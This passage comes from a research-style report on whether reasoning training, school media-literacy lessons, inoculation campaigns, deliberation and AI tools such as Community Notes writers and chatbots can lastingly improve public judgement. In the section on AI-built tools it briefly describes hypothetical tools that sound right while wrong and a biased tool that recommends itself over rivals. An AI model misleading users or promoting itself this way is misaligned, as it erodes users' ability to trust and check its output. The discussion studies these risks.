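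The tournament is better evidence of durability than either of the bias experiments. People took the training at the start of the season, and forecasting continued for about seven months in the first year. But they could reread the material whenever they liked, and they kept practising with regular scores and a public leader board. The untrained volunteers had the same practice, so the lesson added something. The tournament doesn't show how much someone would retain if they took the lesson and then made no forecasts for a year.

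It also does not show transfer in the demanding sense. The events were varied and new, but people were trained and tested on the same task, putting a number on what will happen. Someone who gets better at predicting elections may not get better at judging whether a company's safety report is sound. For judgements about AI, this limitation may be less serious than it seems, because several important ones are forecasts, such as how soon a rival will catch up or whether a dangerous ability will appear in the next model.

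### A year after a workshop

The Center for Applied Rationality trained people for much longer than an hour, in a four-day residential workshop. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared what participants said about themselves shortly before the workshop and about a year after it. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 filled in the second. Their average age was 27.

Many of the answers had improved. Keys measured each change against how much people had differed from one another before the workshop, so a change of 0.3 would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The biggest improvement, 0.45, was in how people went about projects, such as whether they planned for obstacles. Satisfaction with work rose by 0.36, conscientiousness by 0.24 and happiness by 0.19. People reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Their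 incomes, working hours and openness to new ideas did not change.

Hardly any of this measures reasoning. Keys wrote that participants' "epistemics", roughly how well they form beliefs, were not a focus of the study. The survey included four questions on common errors, but to avoid asking anyone the same question twice, he gave each to half the group before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. With so few people, three of the questions detected no bias even before the workshop, so they could hardly show a reduction. The fourth was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of answers were correct, compared with 43% afterwards, a difference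 that chance could easily produce.

In 2012 the Center tried to measure reasoning directly by interviewing people about intellectual topics before a workshop and scoring their thinking. It gave up because the scores were too unreliable and the interviews too laborious. The whole field has this difficulty, since it is much easier to ask people whether they are happier than to find out whether their beliefs have become more accurate. Forecasting is one of the few activities in which accuracy can be scored.

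The study also had no control group. Keys explained that one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. He tested several of the resulting objections. If the people who didn't reply had benefited less, the results would overstate the benefit, but chasing the last two groups until 88% had replied left the average effect unchanged. If participants were steadily improving anyway, those who answered after fifteen months should have gained more than those who answered after six, and they hadn't. People might also tend to come at a low point in their lives and recover without help, but the staff he polled thought participants arrived when their lives were going slightly better than usual.

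These checks make steady growth an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out a burst of change around the time of the workshop. People who give up four days to become more effective may have already decided to change jobs or habits, and would have done so anyway. The workshop also taught people which answers were desirable. For this reason, Keys himself put less trust in the two largest effects, the one on projects and another on whether emotions help or hinder. A small trial in 2012, in which the Center did admit some applicants at random, had also found that participants became emotionally steadier and more confident of solving problems. So the workshop may well have helped people run their lives, but the 2015 study could not show whether it made them right more often.

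### How long it lasts, and for whom

The experiments on games allow a rough estimate of how quickly the benefit of training fades. If bias keeps returning at the rate observed between the first test and the last, half the benefit is gone after about 19 weeks in the first experiment and 27 weeks in the second. The worked example in an earlier section assumed that gains halve every five years. With a half-life of 27 weeks, only about 7% would be left after two years. That figure is probably too low, because people tend to forget fastest at first. But a five-year half-life looks very optimistic for a single session, and none of these trials followed anyone's reasoning for long enough to test it.

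Repetition is a possible remedy, and a practical one when the lesson takes only an hour. An organisation could run it twice a year, or before an important decision. This makes adult training more like maintenance than education, and it suits employers much better than the public, because an employer can schedule the next session for its staff.

The people in these trials were also far from typical. To enter the forecasting tournament, volunteers needed a degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate education and 83% were men. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed 743 of them, found them more intelligent and more politically knowledgeable than the general population. Later seasons attracted similar volunteers. In Pittsburgh, where the researchers paid people to take part, at least 80% had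 been to college. People who attended the Center's workshops had sought out a course in rationality.

Less educated people can benefit too. *Developing expert political judgment* cites a 1990 study in which lessons on weighing costs and benefits improved the judgements of people with and without much education. Less educated people may even gain more, if they start with more errors to correct, but getting them to attend lessons is the bigger obstacle. If a lesson reduces people's errors by 10% and 2% of adults volunteer for it, errors among all adults fall by 0.2%, mostly among people who already reasoned fairly well.

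Officials and AI company employees have similar education to the trial volunteers, but their motives may differ. A tournament forecaster gains nothing by being wrong, whereas a manager whose bonus depends on a launch may prefer not to find a flaw in the safety case. The Paris students are the most useful comparison because their school offered the training to everyone on three degree programmes and 316 of 318 accepted, so the results don't come only from enthusiasts. The students had no money at stake in the racing case, though, and no boss who wanted them to race.

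## Do school lessons and public campaigns have lasting effects?

Schools can teach people who would never volunteer for a course in reasoning. Advertisements can reach adults who have left school, and organisers can invite randomly chosen citizens to spend a weekend discussing politics. Researchers have tested all three, in some cases on thousands of people.

School lessons and public campaigns can leave people with a lasting skill or only a lasting opinion. One pupil might learn to ask what a claim is based on, while another learns only that a certain remedy doesn't work. Both would give the same correct answer if a researcher asked about the remedy a year later, but only the skill would help a pupil judge new claims, such as what a company says about its new AI model.

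### Health claims in African schools

Informed Health Choices is a research project that teaches people to assess claims about medical treatments. Its first school trial took place in central Uganda in 2016, with pupils aged 10 to 12. The researchers recruited 120 schools and randomly chose 60 to receive the lessons (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*). Teachers attended a two-day workshop, then taught nine lessons of 80 minutes in a single term. Pupils read a comic-book story, discussed it and did exercises. They learned twelve ideas, including that one person's experience is weak evidence, that a newer or more expensive treatment may be no better, and that a fair comparison needs two similar groups of people.

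In 2022 the project ran three more trials at once, in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with pupils who were nearly 16 on average. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combines their results, from 244 schools and 11,344 pupils. Teachers in half the schools gave ten 40-minute lessons on nine ideas, using material from a website and rarely handing out anything printed.

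Pupils in both studies took a multiple-choice test at the end of the term and again a year later. Primary pupils needed 13 of 24 correct answers to pass and 20 to show mastery. Secondary pupils needed 9 of 18 to pass and 14 to show mastery.

| Test | Passed, with lessons | Passed, without | Mastery, with lessons | Mastery, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, end of term | 69.0% | 26.8% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
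| Primary, a year later | 80.1% | 51.5% | 28.9% | 4.9% |
| Secondary, end of term | 58.1% | 25.7% | 19.7% | 1.4% |
| Secondary, a year later | 52.6% | 28.7% | 15.5% | 2.4% |

The primary pupils who had the lessons did even better after a year, but the control pupils improved faster, so the gap in pass rates shrank from 42 to 29 percentage points (from 50 to 40 in the adjusted estimates). Nsangi and colleagues couldn't explain the faster improvement. The control schools hadn't yet received the books, and reading had improved about equally in both groups. Perhaps children learned something from taking the first test, in which case the second test understates the lessons' effect, or perhaps they pick up this kind of reasoning as they grow older and the lessons only bring it forward. However, the gap in the share of pupils who reached the mastery standard widened from 18 to 24 points.

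Uneven dropout is a more serious problem. After a year, 62% of pupils in schools with the lessons took the test, compared with 45% in the other schools. Under the assumptions least favourable to the lessons, pupils who had them would have scored 6 percentage points higher on average, instead of about 16.

Chesire and colleagues report that secondary school pupils retained 88% of what they had learned. That figure compares the taught pupils' pass rate with their own earlier one, after allowing for guessing. The benefit relative to the control schools, adjusted for differences between schools, fell from 33 to 26 points, so about 77% of it remained. At that rate, it would halve in a little over two and a half years. The five years assumed in the earlier worked example therefore look less optimistic than they did when compared with the results for the bias games.

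(Chesire and colleagues also say that pupils kept only half of what they learned about one idea, that few treatments have dramatic effects. That seems to be a slip. Their own counts of correct answers imply about 89%.)

The effects of the primary school lessons may have lasted better because the lessons took about twelve hours rather than seven and each child got an exercise book. Practice tests are among the few teaching methods known to improve retention.

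### Do pupils use it?

The test asked about ideas from the lessons, so a good score shows that pupils could apply those ideas when prompted. The Ugandan primary test also included two questions on an idea the lessons had left out, that a change after a treatment may have some other cause. A year later, 36% of the taught pupils answered both correctly, compared with 27% of the others. The taught pupils did somewhat better on this new idea, but the gain was much smaller than on most of the ideas they had studied.

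Chesire and colleagues set a harder task in the secondary schools. They asked ten pupils from each school to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week, say what it was based on and judge whether it was reliable. Among pupils who got the earlier steps right, 62% of those who had taken the lessons judged the claim correctly, compared with 42% of the others. Among all the pupils asked, about 23% of those who had taken the lessons completed the whole task, compared with about 12% of the others, so the lessons nearly doubled the share who could do it, but most of the taught pupils still couldn't.

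The lessons also made no clear difference to the reasons pupils gave for following or ignoring the advice. Personal experience remained by far the most common reason in both groups, although one of the nine ideas was that personal experience alone isn't enough.

Half of the teachers had seen pupils rely on claims that the lessons had used as examples of unreliable ones. Similarly, if a lesson about AI uses a false rumour to illustrate poor reasoning, some pupils will probably come to believe the rumour.

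Teachers gained the most. A year after the secondary lessons, 73% of those who had taught them reached the mastery standard, compared with 13% of teachers in the other schools. The teachers who gave the lessons had attended a workshop, prepared the material and explained it to a class, which is far more practice than any pupil got. They could also already vote, so a school programme has at least one useful effect within its first term.

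### Four sessions in Bihar

A trial in Bihar, India's poorest state, provides better evidence that lessons on one subject can improve judgement on another. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a state agency to offer pupils aged 13 to 18 a free course with a certificate. About 13,600 pupils in 583 villages signed up before the researchers randomly assigned each village a course. In half the villages, pupils had four 90-minute sessions on misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The others had four sessions of conversational English, so that both groups spent similar time with a teacher and classmates.

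The misinformation course covered common biases, ways to check a source, and how to decide whether a story is worth passing on. Its examples were mainly about health. In the last session, one pupil played a parent who repeats a false health claim at dinner and another played the child who has to respond, which is delicate in a place where children are expected to defer to their elders.

In the weeks after the course, interviewers asked the pupils to rate four true and four false health claims. Only two of the eight had come up in class. Pupils who had been offered the course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true claims from false ones, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. This estimate includes pupils who skipped sessions, and only 53% attended all four sessions.

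Four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 of the pupils and found that the advantage was still 0.26 standard deviations. It was 0.31 on political news, which the course hadn't covered, so the pupils can't have been repeating opinions from class. The trials of adult training found little transfer this clear. But the pupils did the same task each time, rating short statements as accurate or inaccurate, which is easier than following a long argument about whether an AI system is safe.

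Amar and colleagues also interviewed one parent or guardian of each pupil and found that parents of pupils who took the course had become better at telling true from false. Some of the benefit therefore reaches voters within months, which weakens the objection that pupils won't be able to vote for years. It would be worth repeating the trial just to measure this effect and find out whether it lasts.

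The course had less effect on pupils' behaviour. Interviewers offered them a chance to win a subscription to either a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" who would help the local government correct rumours in a crisis. Overall, the course didn't change their choices. Boys became more willing to act, but girls didn't, perhaps because local custom makes it harder for girls to contradict people.

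One weakness of the design is that the two courses had different kinds of teachers. A media literacy organisation chose the misinformation teachers from 400 applicants, and they included journalists and fact-checkers. A local consultant recruited the English teachers. Part of the effect may come from having an impressive teacher, and an ordinary school might not be able to reproduce that part.

Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an earlier, shorter lesson in India during the 2019 election. In an experiment with 1,224 people, an hour of in-person training had no detectable effect. The Bihar course lasted six times as long and was spread over three months, which probably explains some of the difference in results, but its students were also younger and had chosen to enrol.

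### Inoculation and boosters

Other researchers have tried to protect people from misinformation with lessons that take only a few minutes. Psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weak version of the misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it. In the classical theory, the warning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to resist, and the example prepares them to argue back. A rival theory is that inoculation works for as long as people remember what it taught them.

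*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, on how quickly the effect fades and why. One used a text that prepared people for a misleading petition about climate science. Another used *Bad News*, a game in which players spread their own misinformation on an imaginary social network and so learn six common tricks. The other three used videos about manipulative emotional language.

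The table shows effect sizes, measured here against a control group. Some people also received a booster after eight to ten days.

| Format | Straight after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be chance) | none detected | none detected |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and then faded more slowly, as memories do. The video started with a much smaller effect but kept more than three quarters of it for a month. In their discussion, Maertens and colleagues say that video effects stopped being significant within two weeks, but their final video experiment found a significant effect after 29 days without a booster. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether any effect remains after a year.

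A booster video that reminded people how to spot the trick gave the highest figure in the last row, 0.44. One that only reminded them of the danger gave 0.26, hardly more than no booster, and didn't make people more motivated to protect themselves. How much people remembered was the best predictor of how well they resisted. A government that wants a lasting effect should therefore repeat the lesson on how to spot the trick rather than the warning about the danger. The benefit of a booster isn't certain, though, because with the text, the difference between people who received one and people who didn't could have been due to chance.

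The text also taught something different from the video. The researchers measured its effect by asking what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Without inoculation, the petition lowered people's average estimate from 84% to 80%. With inoculation, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%. The inoculated group ended up with a more accurate opinion about climate science, which is unlikely to help them judge claims about AI. A similar message about AI would be a targeted intervention, because it would work only if its writers knew in advance which false claim was coming. The videos taught people to recognize a trick used in arguments about many subjects, so they come closer to improving reasoning in general.

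### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation helps people tell good information from bad or merely makes them distrust everything. Suppose someone rates true headlines 6 out of 7 for reliability and false ones 4. After playing a game about misinformation, she rates true headlines 5 and false ones 3. She is no better at telling them apart, because the gap between her ratings is still 2 points. But researchers who asked only about false headlines would see a one-point improvement.

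The experiment with *Bad News* doesn't show whether inoculation helps people tell misleading posts from reliable ones, because the researchers measured only how reliable people thought misleading posts were. In the video experiments, people rated both manipulative and neutral posts, and inoculation widened the gap between their ratings of the two. So at least some inoculation improves judgement, though modestly.

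In Bihar, the course mostly lowered belief in false claims, but it also slightly lowered belief in true ones. Four months later, it still reduced belief in false claims but no longer reduced belief in true ones. Amar and colleagues thought a little extra scepticism was acceptable where people believe nearly everything they hear and leading television channels broadcast doctored footage. They may be right about Bihar, but the same lesson could do harm in a country where many people already distrust scientists and the press.

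Indiscriminate doubt would be especially harmful with AI, because some true claims about it sound like science fiction. A voter who has learned to distrust emotional language might reject a false rumour about a chatbot, but also a well-supported warning from a scientist who sounds frightened.

### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polling brings together a random sample of citizens to discuss public issues and compares their opinions before and after. In late 2019, an experiment called America in One Room gathered more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for three days to discuss five major issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports a follow-up survey of the participants and a control group about a year later. The two groups differed significantly in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted.

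A change in behaviour a year after one weekend is impressive, and actual votes are better evidence than quiz answers, but this isn't evidence of a reasoning skill. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, reports that the effects were strongest among participants who had come to follow politics more closely. Someone who follows politics more may learn more, but may also just read more articles that support their side. An earlier paper on the event, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), was also about how discussion affects people's political divisions. To find out whether participants reasoned better, researchers would have had to give them and the control group new claims to judge,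 as Amar and colleagues did in Bihar.

A lasting opinion or habit can still be valuable. If people spent a weekend discussing AI and then followed the subject for the next year, politicians might notice, which could help even if the participants got no better at weighing evidence on other subjects.

### From a trial to a whole country

Of these methods, online video reaches people fastest. According to Maertens and colleagues, inoculation videos shown as YouTube advertisements reached more than 5 million users in the United States, and similar videos had over 42 million views in Germany. A government could run such a campaign within months and repeat it before an election, but the improvement would be small and would fade unless the campaign were repeated often.

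School lessons have larger effects and take little teacher time per pupil. In the Ugandan primary school trial, each teacher spent about 28 hours on a two-day workshop and twelve hours of lessons. With 75 pupils per teacher, that is about 22 minutes per pupil, not counting preparation time or the cost of the books.

The Bihar course needs more teachers because its classes were smaller, but it still seems possible on a large scale. Perhaps 16 million of the state's 127 million people are the right age. In the trial, 50 teachers taught about 6,800 pupils in four months, giving only about three sessions a week. If full-time teachers gave 15 sessions a week and ran the course three times a year, about 8,000 of them could reach every pupil in a year. This estimate ignores travel between villages and the difficulty of finding 8,000 people as good as the 50 in the trial, but it suggests that the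 number of teachers isn't the main obstacle.

Getting the lessons into the school day is harder. In the secondary trials, a lesson planned for 40 minutes sometimes took 120, and some teachers found it stressful to take time from other subjects. Teachers, pupils and officials all said that the lessons wouldn't spread unless they became part of the curriculum and the national exams. That takes years, as England's reform shows. The Wire's *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation* also lists a lack of dedicated funding, poor teacher training and the absence of a coordinated policy as barriers. The Stanford Social Innovation Review adds that some of the politicians who would have to approve the lessons spread misinformation themselves or benefit from it.

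Weekends of discussion are the hardest to extend to the whole public. The United States has well over 150 million registered voters, so including them all would take more than 300,000 events of 500 people each. Organisers would also have to pay for travel and hotels. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* examines whether automated discussions could give the wider public some of the same benefits.

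### Claims about a new technology

None of these trials tested how people reason about a new technology whose effects experts dispute. The closest test was in Bihar, where one of the four false claims was that mobile phone towers cause cancer, but mobile phones aren't new and the researchers treated the claim as simply false. The course reduced belief in it by 0.18 standard deviations, the smallest effect of the four. The largest was 0.44, for the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19. One of the deliberation experiments, a national event for more than 400 young voters in July 2024, covered the regulation of social media. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* studies how the participants' attitudes and voting intentions changed, which again concerns opinions more than skill.

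The health lessons did include a relevant idea, that a treatment isn't better just because it is new. A year later, 74% of the taught primary pupils in Uganda answered both questions on it correctly, compared with 49% of the others. Of the ideas taught in the secondary trials, pupils best understood a similar warning not to be swayed by new or impressive technology. Learning this should make people less gullible about advertisements for AI products, but it doesn't help them avoid the opposite mistake of assuming that a technology is dangerous because it is new.

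Pupils learned much less about conflicts of interest. A year after the lessons, 47% of primary pupils who had taken them answered both questions on this idea correctly, compared with 37% of those who had not. After adjustment, this was the smallest gain among the twelve ideas. That is worrying because much of what the public hears about AI comes from companies that sell it.

Another difficulty is that the health lessons teach people to look for fair comparisons between similar groups. This is useful advice for judging a medicine, which doctors can give to some patients and not to others, but nobody can test the risk from superintelligence this way because we have no other worlds to compare with ours. People judging that risk must weigh indirect evidence, such as how existing AI systems behave in tests, and none of the school trials measured whether pupils could do that.

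A better test wouldn't be hard to run. At the end of a course, researchers could ask pupils and a control group to give probabilities for a dozen claims about AI that will turn out true or false within a year. Half the claims should be alarming and half reassuring, so that pupils who had only learned to doubt everything would gain no advantage.

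## Can AI tools improve reasoning fast enough?

A school course reaches one class at a time, and adults start to lose what they learned in a training session within weeks. Software spreads faster, because a program that helps one official check a claim can help a million other people the next day, and when the developers improve it, every user gets the better version. So some people who expect transformative AI soon have switched from training people to building epistemic tools, hoping that AI can improve reasoning within months rather than the decades education takes.

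The best-developed version of this plan is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought considered rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk today, but thought that the same progress could give people better means of dealing with it. It suggested that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be speeding up useful AI applications, and that more than half might eventually do so. (Those shares include people working on tools for negotiation and for automating safety research.)

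### Which tools, and how to speed them up

Forethought hoped for AI forecasting systems that would warn people about new technologies and their consequences. If such a system had a good enough track record, rival governments might trust it and so form the same expectations. Fact-checking systems would help people decide what to rely on, partly by rating other AI systems for truthfulness. Forethought also wanted AI to help with philosophy, because a subtle moral mistake could be catastrophic if people built it into powerful systems.

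Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so a small group can only make them arrive sooner. Suppose the group wants a program that warns officials when they are about to make a serious mistake. It could collect examples of past mistakes for developers to train on, and publish a test of how well a program catches them, since developers tend to improve whatever a test measures. It could write scaffolding, the software around an AI model that lets it search, use other programs and check its own work. It could ask an AI company for computing power. It could also work on obstacles outside the AI that stop officials from using the program, such as a confusing screen or worries about privacy.

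A group can do most of this without anyone's permission. Forethought saw that as a big advantage over trying to delay dangerous AI, which often fails if a single developer refuses. It thought a group might bring forward tools that obviously make money by weeks or a few months, and tools that are harder to imagine or sell by many months or even years. It didn't expect to speed up any important tool by decades.

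### Why a few months could matter

A gain of six months can matter for AI tools, though it would be trivial for a school reform, because the danger from AI is also changing month by month. A tool that reduces a risk is much more useful if it arrives before the AI ability that creates the risk.

Suppose an important decision about AI is equally likely to come in any of the next 24 months. A tool that is ready after 15 months will be in time in 9 cases out of 24, or about 38%. If extra effort gets it ready after 9 months, that rises to 15 cases out of 24, or about 63%, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the decision could come at any point in the next 20 years, the same six months would add only 2.5 points. Speeding up a tool is therefore worth ten times as much on the shorter timeline, and a slow approach loses most of its value there.

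The calculation assumes that the group gains six months. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives several reasons why it might not. Investors may already be funding the best ideas. If a charity pays for a tool, a company that would have built it may do something else. AI may soon be able to reproduce a year of the group's programming for almost nothing. A new kind of model may also make the work useless, as deep learning did with older translation software.

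Forethought's answer was to choose tools that the market neglects and work that AI won't soon do cheaply. A good collection of human judgements should still be useful with next year's models, while scaffolding written for one model may not be. An advantage that lasts only a few months can be worth having if an important decision is made in that time. This approach seems right, but it favours some tools over others. Investors will pay for good forecasts because they can trade on them, so a charity probably adds less by working on forecasting tools than on tools for philosophy, which have few customers.

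Some people also worry that building any AI application brings transformative AI closer. Forethought expected this effect to be very small for an application such as a negotiation program, which might attract investment to AI but might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. It conceded that automating research in one field could help to automate it in others, and said that anyone who thinks rapid AI progress is dangerous should count this as a drawback.

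### When AI builds the tools

Forethought's later article *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens once AI does most of the development work. Two years before it was published, the main obstacle to good epistemic tools was that the models weren't good enough. By publication, Forethought was fairly confident that developers could build several very useful tools with existing models but hadn't done so. When AI can design, program and test software by itself, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly.

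It will then be hard to know whether these tools are any good. AI has become good at programming partly because a computer can check whether a program works. Forecasts are also easy to check, if one waits. But no test can show whether an explanation of a moral problem makes it clearer or merely feels satisfying. Developers can ask people to judge, which works for now, but human judgement gets relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper.

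Suppose a tool needs 100 hours of programming and 20 hours of expert judgement. If AI cuts the programming to one hour, the total falls from 120 hours to 21, so development is less than six times as fast even though programming is a hundred times as fast. Expert judgement now takes 95% of the time. To go much faster, developers would have to let AI do the judging, and they would need some reason to think that its mistakes will shrink over successive rounds of training rather than grow.

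If they get this wrong, they might produce a tool that sounds right even when it is wrong. Forethought called this danger epistemic misalignment and gave the example of people handing the universe to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. It also worried about trust lock-in, where a mediocre or biased tool becomes popular early, recommends itself over its rivals and is then hard to replace. To guard against this, Forethought recommended tools that outsiders can inspect, and suggested that organisations that can't afford to build the best tools could publish evaluations of them.

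These problems delay some subjects more than others. Automated research could improve forecasting quickly because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Researchers could also test methods on past events, using models trained only on text from before those events. Philosophy will probably improve last, although it is the subject in which Forethought most feared subtle mistakes. Better computers don't help people give their opinions any faster, so Forethought advised collecting human judgements now.

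### From a fellowship to a prize

The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator for new organisations, offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, a twelve-week programme in the San Francisco Bay Area from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Fellows were to explore possible tools, build prototypes and present them to funders at the end. The last day was less than four months after the application deadline, a period about as long as the course in Bihar.

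Building prototypes in that time is easier than attracting users. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, someone asked what had become of the fellowship and was told that several projects were continuing, several of them with the Foundation's support, and that the Foundation hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships.

One project the Foundation funded reached the public quickly. Through Community Notes, users of X (formerly Twitter) write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In September 2025, X began to accept notes written by AI, though humans still do all the rating. The blogger nathanpmyoung reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that his team's program had written the first AI note to be approved. He doubted that the team would have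 done the work without funding from the Foundation and the donor Jaan Tallinn.

The program was a chain of existing products. When enough users had asked for a note on a post, one AI model searched the web and summarised what it found. Another drafted a note, and further checks confirmed that the cited page existed and supported the note, and that the original post wasn't a joke. People saw the team's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. Even so, nathanpmyoung called the program mediocre. It tended to write that something hadn't happened when a few search results didn't mention it, a mistake that a reasoning course would warn against.

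In 2026 the Foundation (FLF) set up a competition for ways of using AI to investigate disputed questions. Entrants had to show how their method would handle the origin of COVID-19, the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. Such questions are hard to investigate even for careful people. On COVID, six analyses that applied the rules of probability to the same evidence gave answers that differed by 23 orders of magnitude. FLF thought good investigations are rare mainly because they take so much diligence, which AI could supply. But it also thought existing tools mostly produce notes for one person that others can't check or build on. By October it had awarded more than $200,000. It had asked only for improvements to parts of a system for investigating such questions, so a minister couldn't yet have used the results to settle an argument about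 AI.

### Half the notes on X

Community Notes is the best evidence so far that an AI tool can spread within months. Before AI took part, more than 90% of notes never appeared, and those that did took an average of 14 days, by which time most readers had moved on (Fortune, 2025). According to an early count in Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day.

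The share then grew quickly. By June 2026, a single AI program was writing 52% of the notes that raters approved, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. On 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, its note came first. Its notes took up only 22% of the raters' work. The researchers work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, and they built the program they were evaluating. However, *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, from the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, also puts the bots' share of notes at roughly half.

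AI seems mostly to have added to what people were already writing. Miller and colleagues found that 86% more notes were approved per day in September 2026 than just before AI writers joined. If the program's share was still 52%, everyone else was producing 0.48 × 1.86, or about 89%, of the earlier total. So other writers' output had fallen by perhaps a tenth, while the program was adding nearly as much as the whole system used to produce.

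In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, independent researchers Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones on a 100-point scale of helpfulness. The raters' tags also suggested that the AI notes were more neutral and cited better sources.

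Yet raters approved only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attributed the gap to timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had complained about it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came before the AI ones. Late notes get fewer ratings, and the system marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in approval could have been due to chance.

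When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three political groups, the AI notes led by about 10 points among left-leaning and central raters, but by only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where there are recognised authorities to cite, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Claims about the risks of AI often have no recognised authority to cite either, so an AI note writer might do worse on those than its overall record suggests.

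Not everyone could build such a system in nine months. Community Notes began in January 2021, and by the time AI joined, it already had raters, a formula for finding agreement and a place on X to show notes. X could add AI without anyone else's permission. Outsiders found it harder to take part. Of 65 AI accounts that tried to qualify as note writers, 32 published a note for rating, and 19 were still active when Miller and colleagues counted.

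No one has shown that readers of the notes reason better, either. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once a note appeared, so the notes clearly affect whether people share that post. This doesn't show whether the same people are harder to fool on another website. The experiments on AI conversations are more useful for answering that question.

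### Eight minutes with a chatbot

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and give their evidence. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. In one group, the AI tried to talk people out of the theory by responding to the evidence they had given. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic.

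The argument took about eight minutes on average and reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. The effect hadn't shrunk when the researchers asked again after ten days and after two months, whereas the inoculation game's effect had disappeared within a month. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged one misleading and the rest true.

In a later experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025) reports that belief fell by a similar amount either way, which suggests that people weren't just deferring to the AI because they think of computers as objective. The dialogues also weakened mistaken beliefs that weren't conspiracy theories. The facts seem to account for most of the effect,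 and an AI has an advantage mainly because it can immediately produce the relevant ones for whatever a person believes.

But the lasting change was in these people's opinion of a particular theory, not in their skill at judging claims. In the 2024 experiment, their belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, though only slightly. Rani, Danry and colleagues tested for the skill directly in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025). Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI, then judged new items alone. With the AI's help they were 21% more accurate. By the fourth week, their accuracy without help had fallen by 15%. The study was small and somebody should repeat it, but it is the closest anyone has come to testing whether talking to a good tool makes people better judges.

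### Help with forecasts and disagreements

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions about future events and gave them an AI model they could consult. One group's model had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and another's to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had a weaker model that wouldn't make predictions.

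Both of the stronger assistants, the good adviser and the bad one, made people between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group. Strangely, the bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. Without one question that had produced some extreme answers, the good adviser improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Perhaps people ignored the bad advice and used the facts that came with it, or perhaps discussing a question with any capable model makes people think harder. Either way, people benefited the first time they used the program.

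AI can also forecast without a human partner. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* describes a forecasting contest in which the best bot came 9th out of 2,975 mostly human entrants. If bots continue to improve, an official may soon get the best forecast by copying the bot's number, without reasoning about the question herself.

A third use of AI is to help people who disagree find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, the members ranked and criticised them, and the AI revised the top-ranked one. According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), people preferred the AI's statements to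 those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

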